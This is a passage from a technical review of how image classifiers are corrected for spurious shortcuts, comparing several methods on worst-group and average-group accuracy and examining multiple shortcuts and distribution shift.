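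All the methods started from the same biased networks, and each of the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The table gives the gain in average group accuracy over the four datasets that have two versions, calculated from the study's results with true attribute labels.

| Method | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| GroupDRO | 8.2 | 5.1 |
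| P-ClArC | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 18.4 | 11.9 |
| CFKD | 25.4 | 15.4 |

Every method gained more on the symmetric versions, but the uncorrected networks were also worse there, so they had more room to improve. The gains were fairly similar as a share of the gap between the uncorrected networks' accuracy and perfect accuracy. CFKD closed 60% of that gap on the symmetric versions and 51% on the asymmetric ones, while DFR closed about 9% and 10%. This agrees with the study's conclusion that no method systematically favoured one version.

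The concept-based methods did well, but the comparison was uneven. DFR had to reuse 32 training images that most of the networks already classified perfectly, so there was little left to learn from them. CFKD had a teacher trained on balanced data, and it creates additional images for the smallest groups, so its gain reflects both a weaker correlation and more data. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC add no images and do not rebalance the groups, so their results are better evidence that acting on the attribute itself can help.

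On Squares, RR-ClArC and CFKD also moved the decision boundary much closer to vertical, which is direct evidence that the model relies less on the attribute. P-ClArC improved the boundary too. On the symmetric version, its WGA was only 37.3%, below GroupDRO's 50.3%, but its average group accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 61.3% for GroupDRO. Ranking the two by WGA alone would favor GroupDRO, even though its classifier was close to guessing.

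Individual scores in this study are very noisy. When the researchers repeated the experiment with attribute labels inferred by grouping the networks' explanations, RR-ClArC's WGA on symmetric Squares changed from 53.6% to 75.2%, even though only about three of the 1,000 inferred labels were wrong. With two validation images per small group, the choice of the final model depends largely on chance. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the generated tissue images caused the drop, because judging them requires a pathologist.

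### Several shortcuts at once

A correction can remove one shortcut and leave another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) studies this problem with UrbanCars, a dataset for training models to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image contains two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Each shortcut independently agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, so both disagree with it in only 0.25%, or about 20 of 8,000. Li and colleagues found that correcting one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on the other.

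An extension of the Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Suppose the car, the background and the object are equally easy to read, each with a separability of 2, and an evaluator removes only the background's correlation. The accuracies are original calculations.

| Test images | Both correlations present | Background correlation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 99.0% | 97.3% |
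| Only the background conflicts | 87.3% | 97.3% |
| Only the object conflicts | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| Both conflict | 48.4% | 70.9% |

The best classifier's weight on the object rises slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55. But accuracy on images where only the object conflicts falls by 16.4 points, mostly because a matching background no longer compensates for the misleading object.

If both kinds of object were equally common in each group, an evaluator who divided the test images only by label and background would see WGA rise from 67.9% to 84.1%. A background swap would also give a perfect result. Neither test would reveal the model's greater reliance on the object. To detect it, the evaluator needs to define groups by both shortcuts and swap each shortcut separately, then both together.

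Li and colleagues' last-layer ensemble is designed to handle several shortcuts, but it does not solve the problem completely. In Wang and Lu's experiments, it reached a WGA of 72.1% over the eight UrbanCars groups, 3.2 points above GroupDRO.

### When the cause of a gain does not matter

Someone deploying a classifier may reasonably object that patients and users care about its errors, not the scientific question these tests address. If WGA measures the errors that matter, a model with a higher WGA is better whatever it relies on. In the Gaussian example with rare waterbirds, balancing the classes keeps the shortcut but gives a higher WGA than removing the correlation does. The classifier with the shortcut is therefore the right choice for a user who wants the best guarantee for those four groups.

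This argument holds if the groups cover everyone the model will serve, the test set contains enough examples of each group, and the images within each group stay the same after deployment. A hospital with two scanners and no plans to replace them may nearly meet these conditions. It can measure accuracy for ill and healthy patients on each scanner, and doesn't need to test whether the network recognises the scanner.

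The argument fails when the attribute changes within a group. Suppose new photographs show the same birds on more distinctive backgrounds, so that the average background feature is twice as far from the midpoint between land and water. The group labels and proportions are unchanged, but the WGA of the class-balanced classifier falls from 78.7% to 61.0%. The classifier that ignores the background stays at 73.8%. A new scanner, a different hospital or a second shortcut not covered by the group labels can have a similar effect.

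Reliance also matters if the developer wants to claim that a method removes spurious correlations, or if another team will reuse the features. In some applications, using the attribute is objectionable in itself. For example, an employer may not be entitled to consider an applicant's sex, even if the model is equally accurate for men and women. WGA cannot show that such a model ignores the attribute, so the evaluator has to test for reliance directly.
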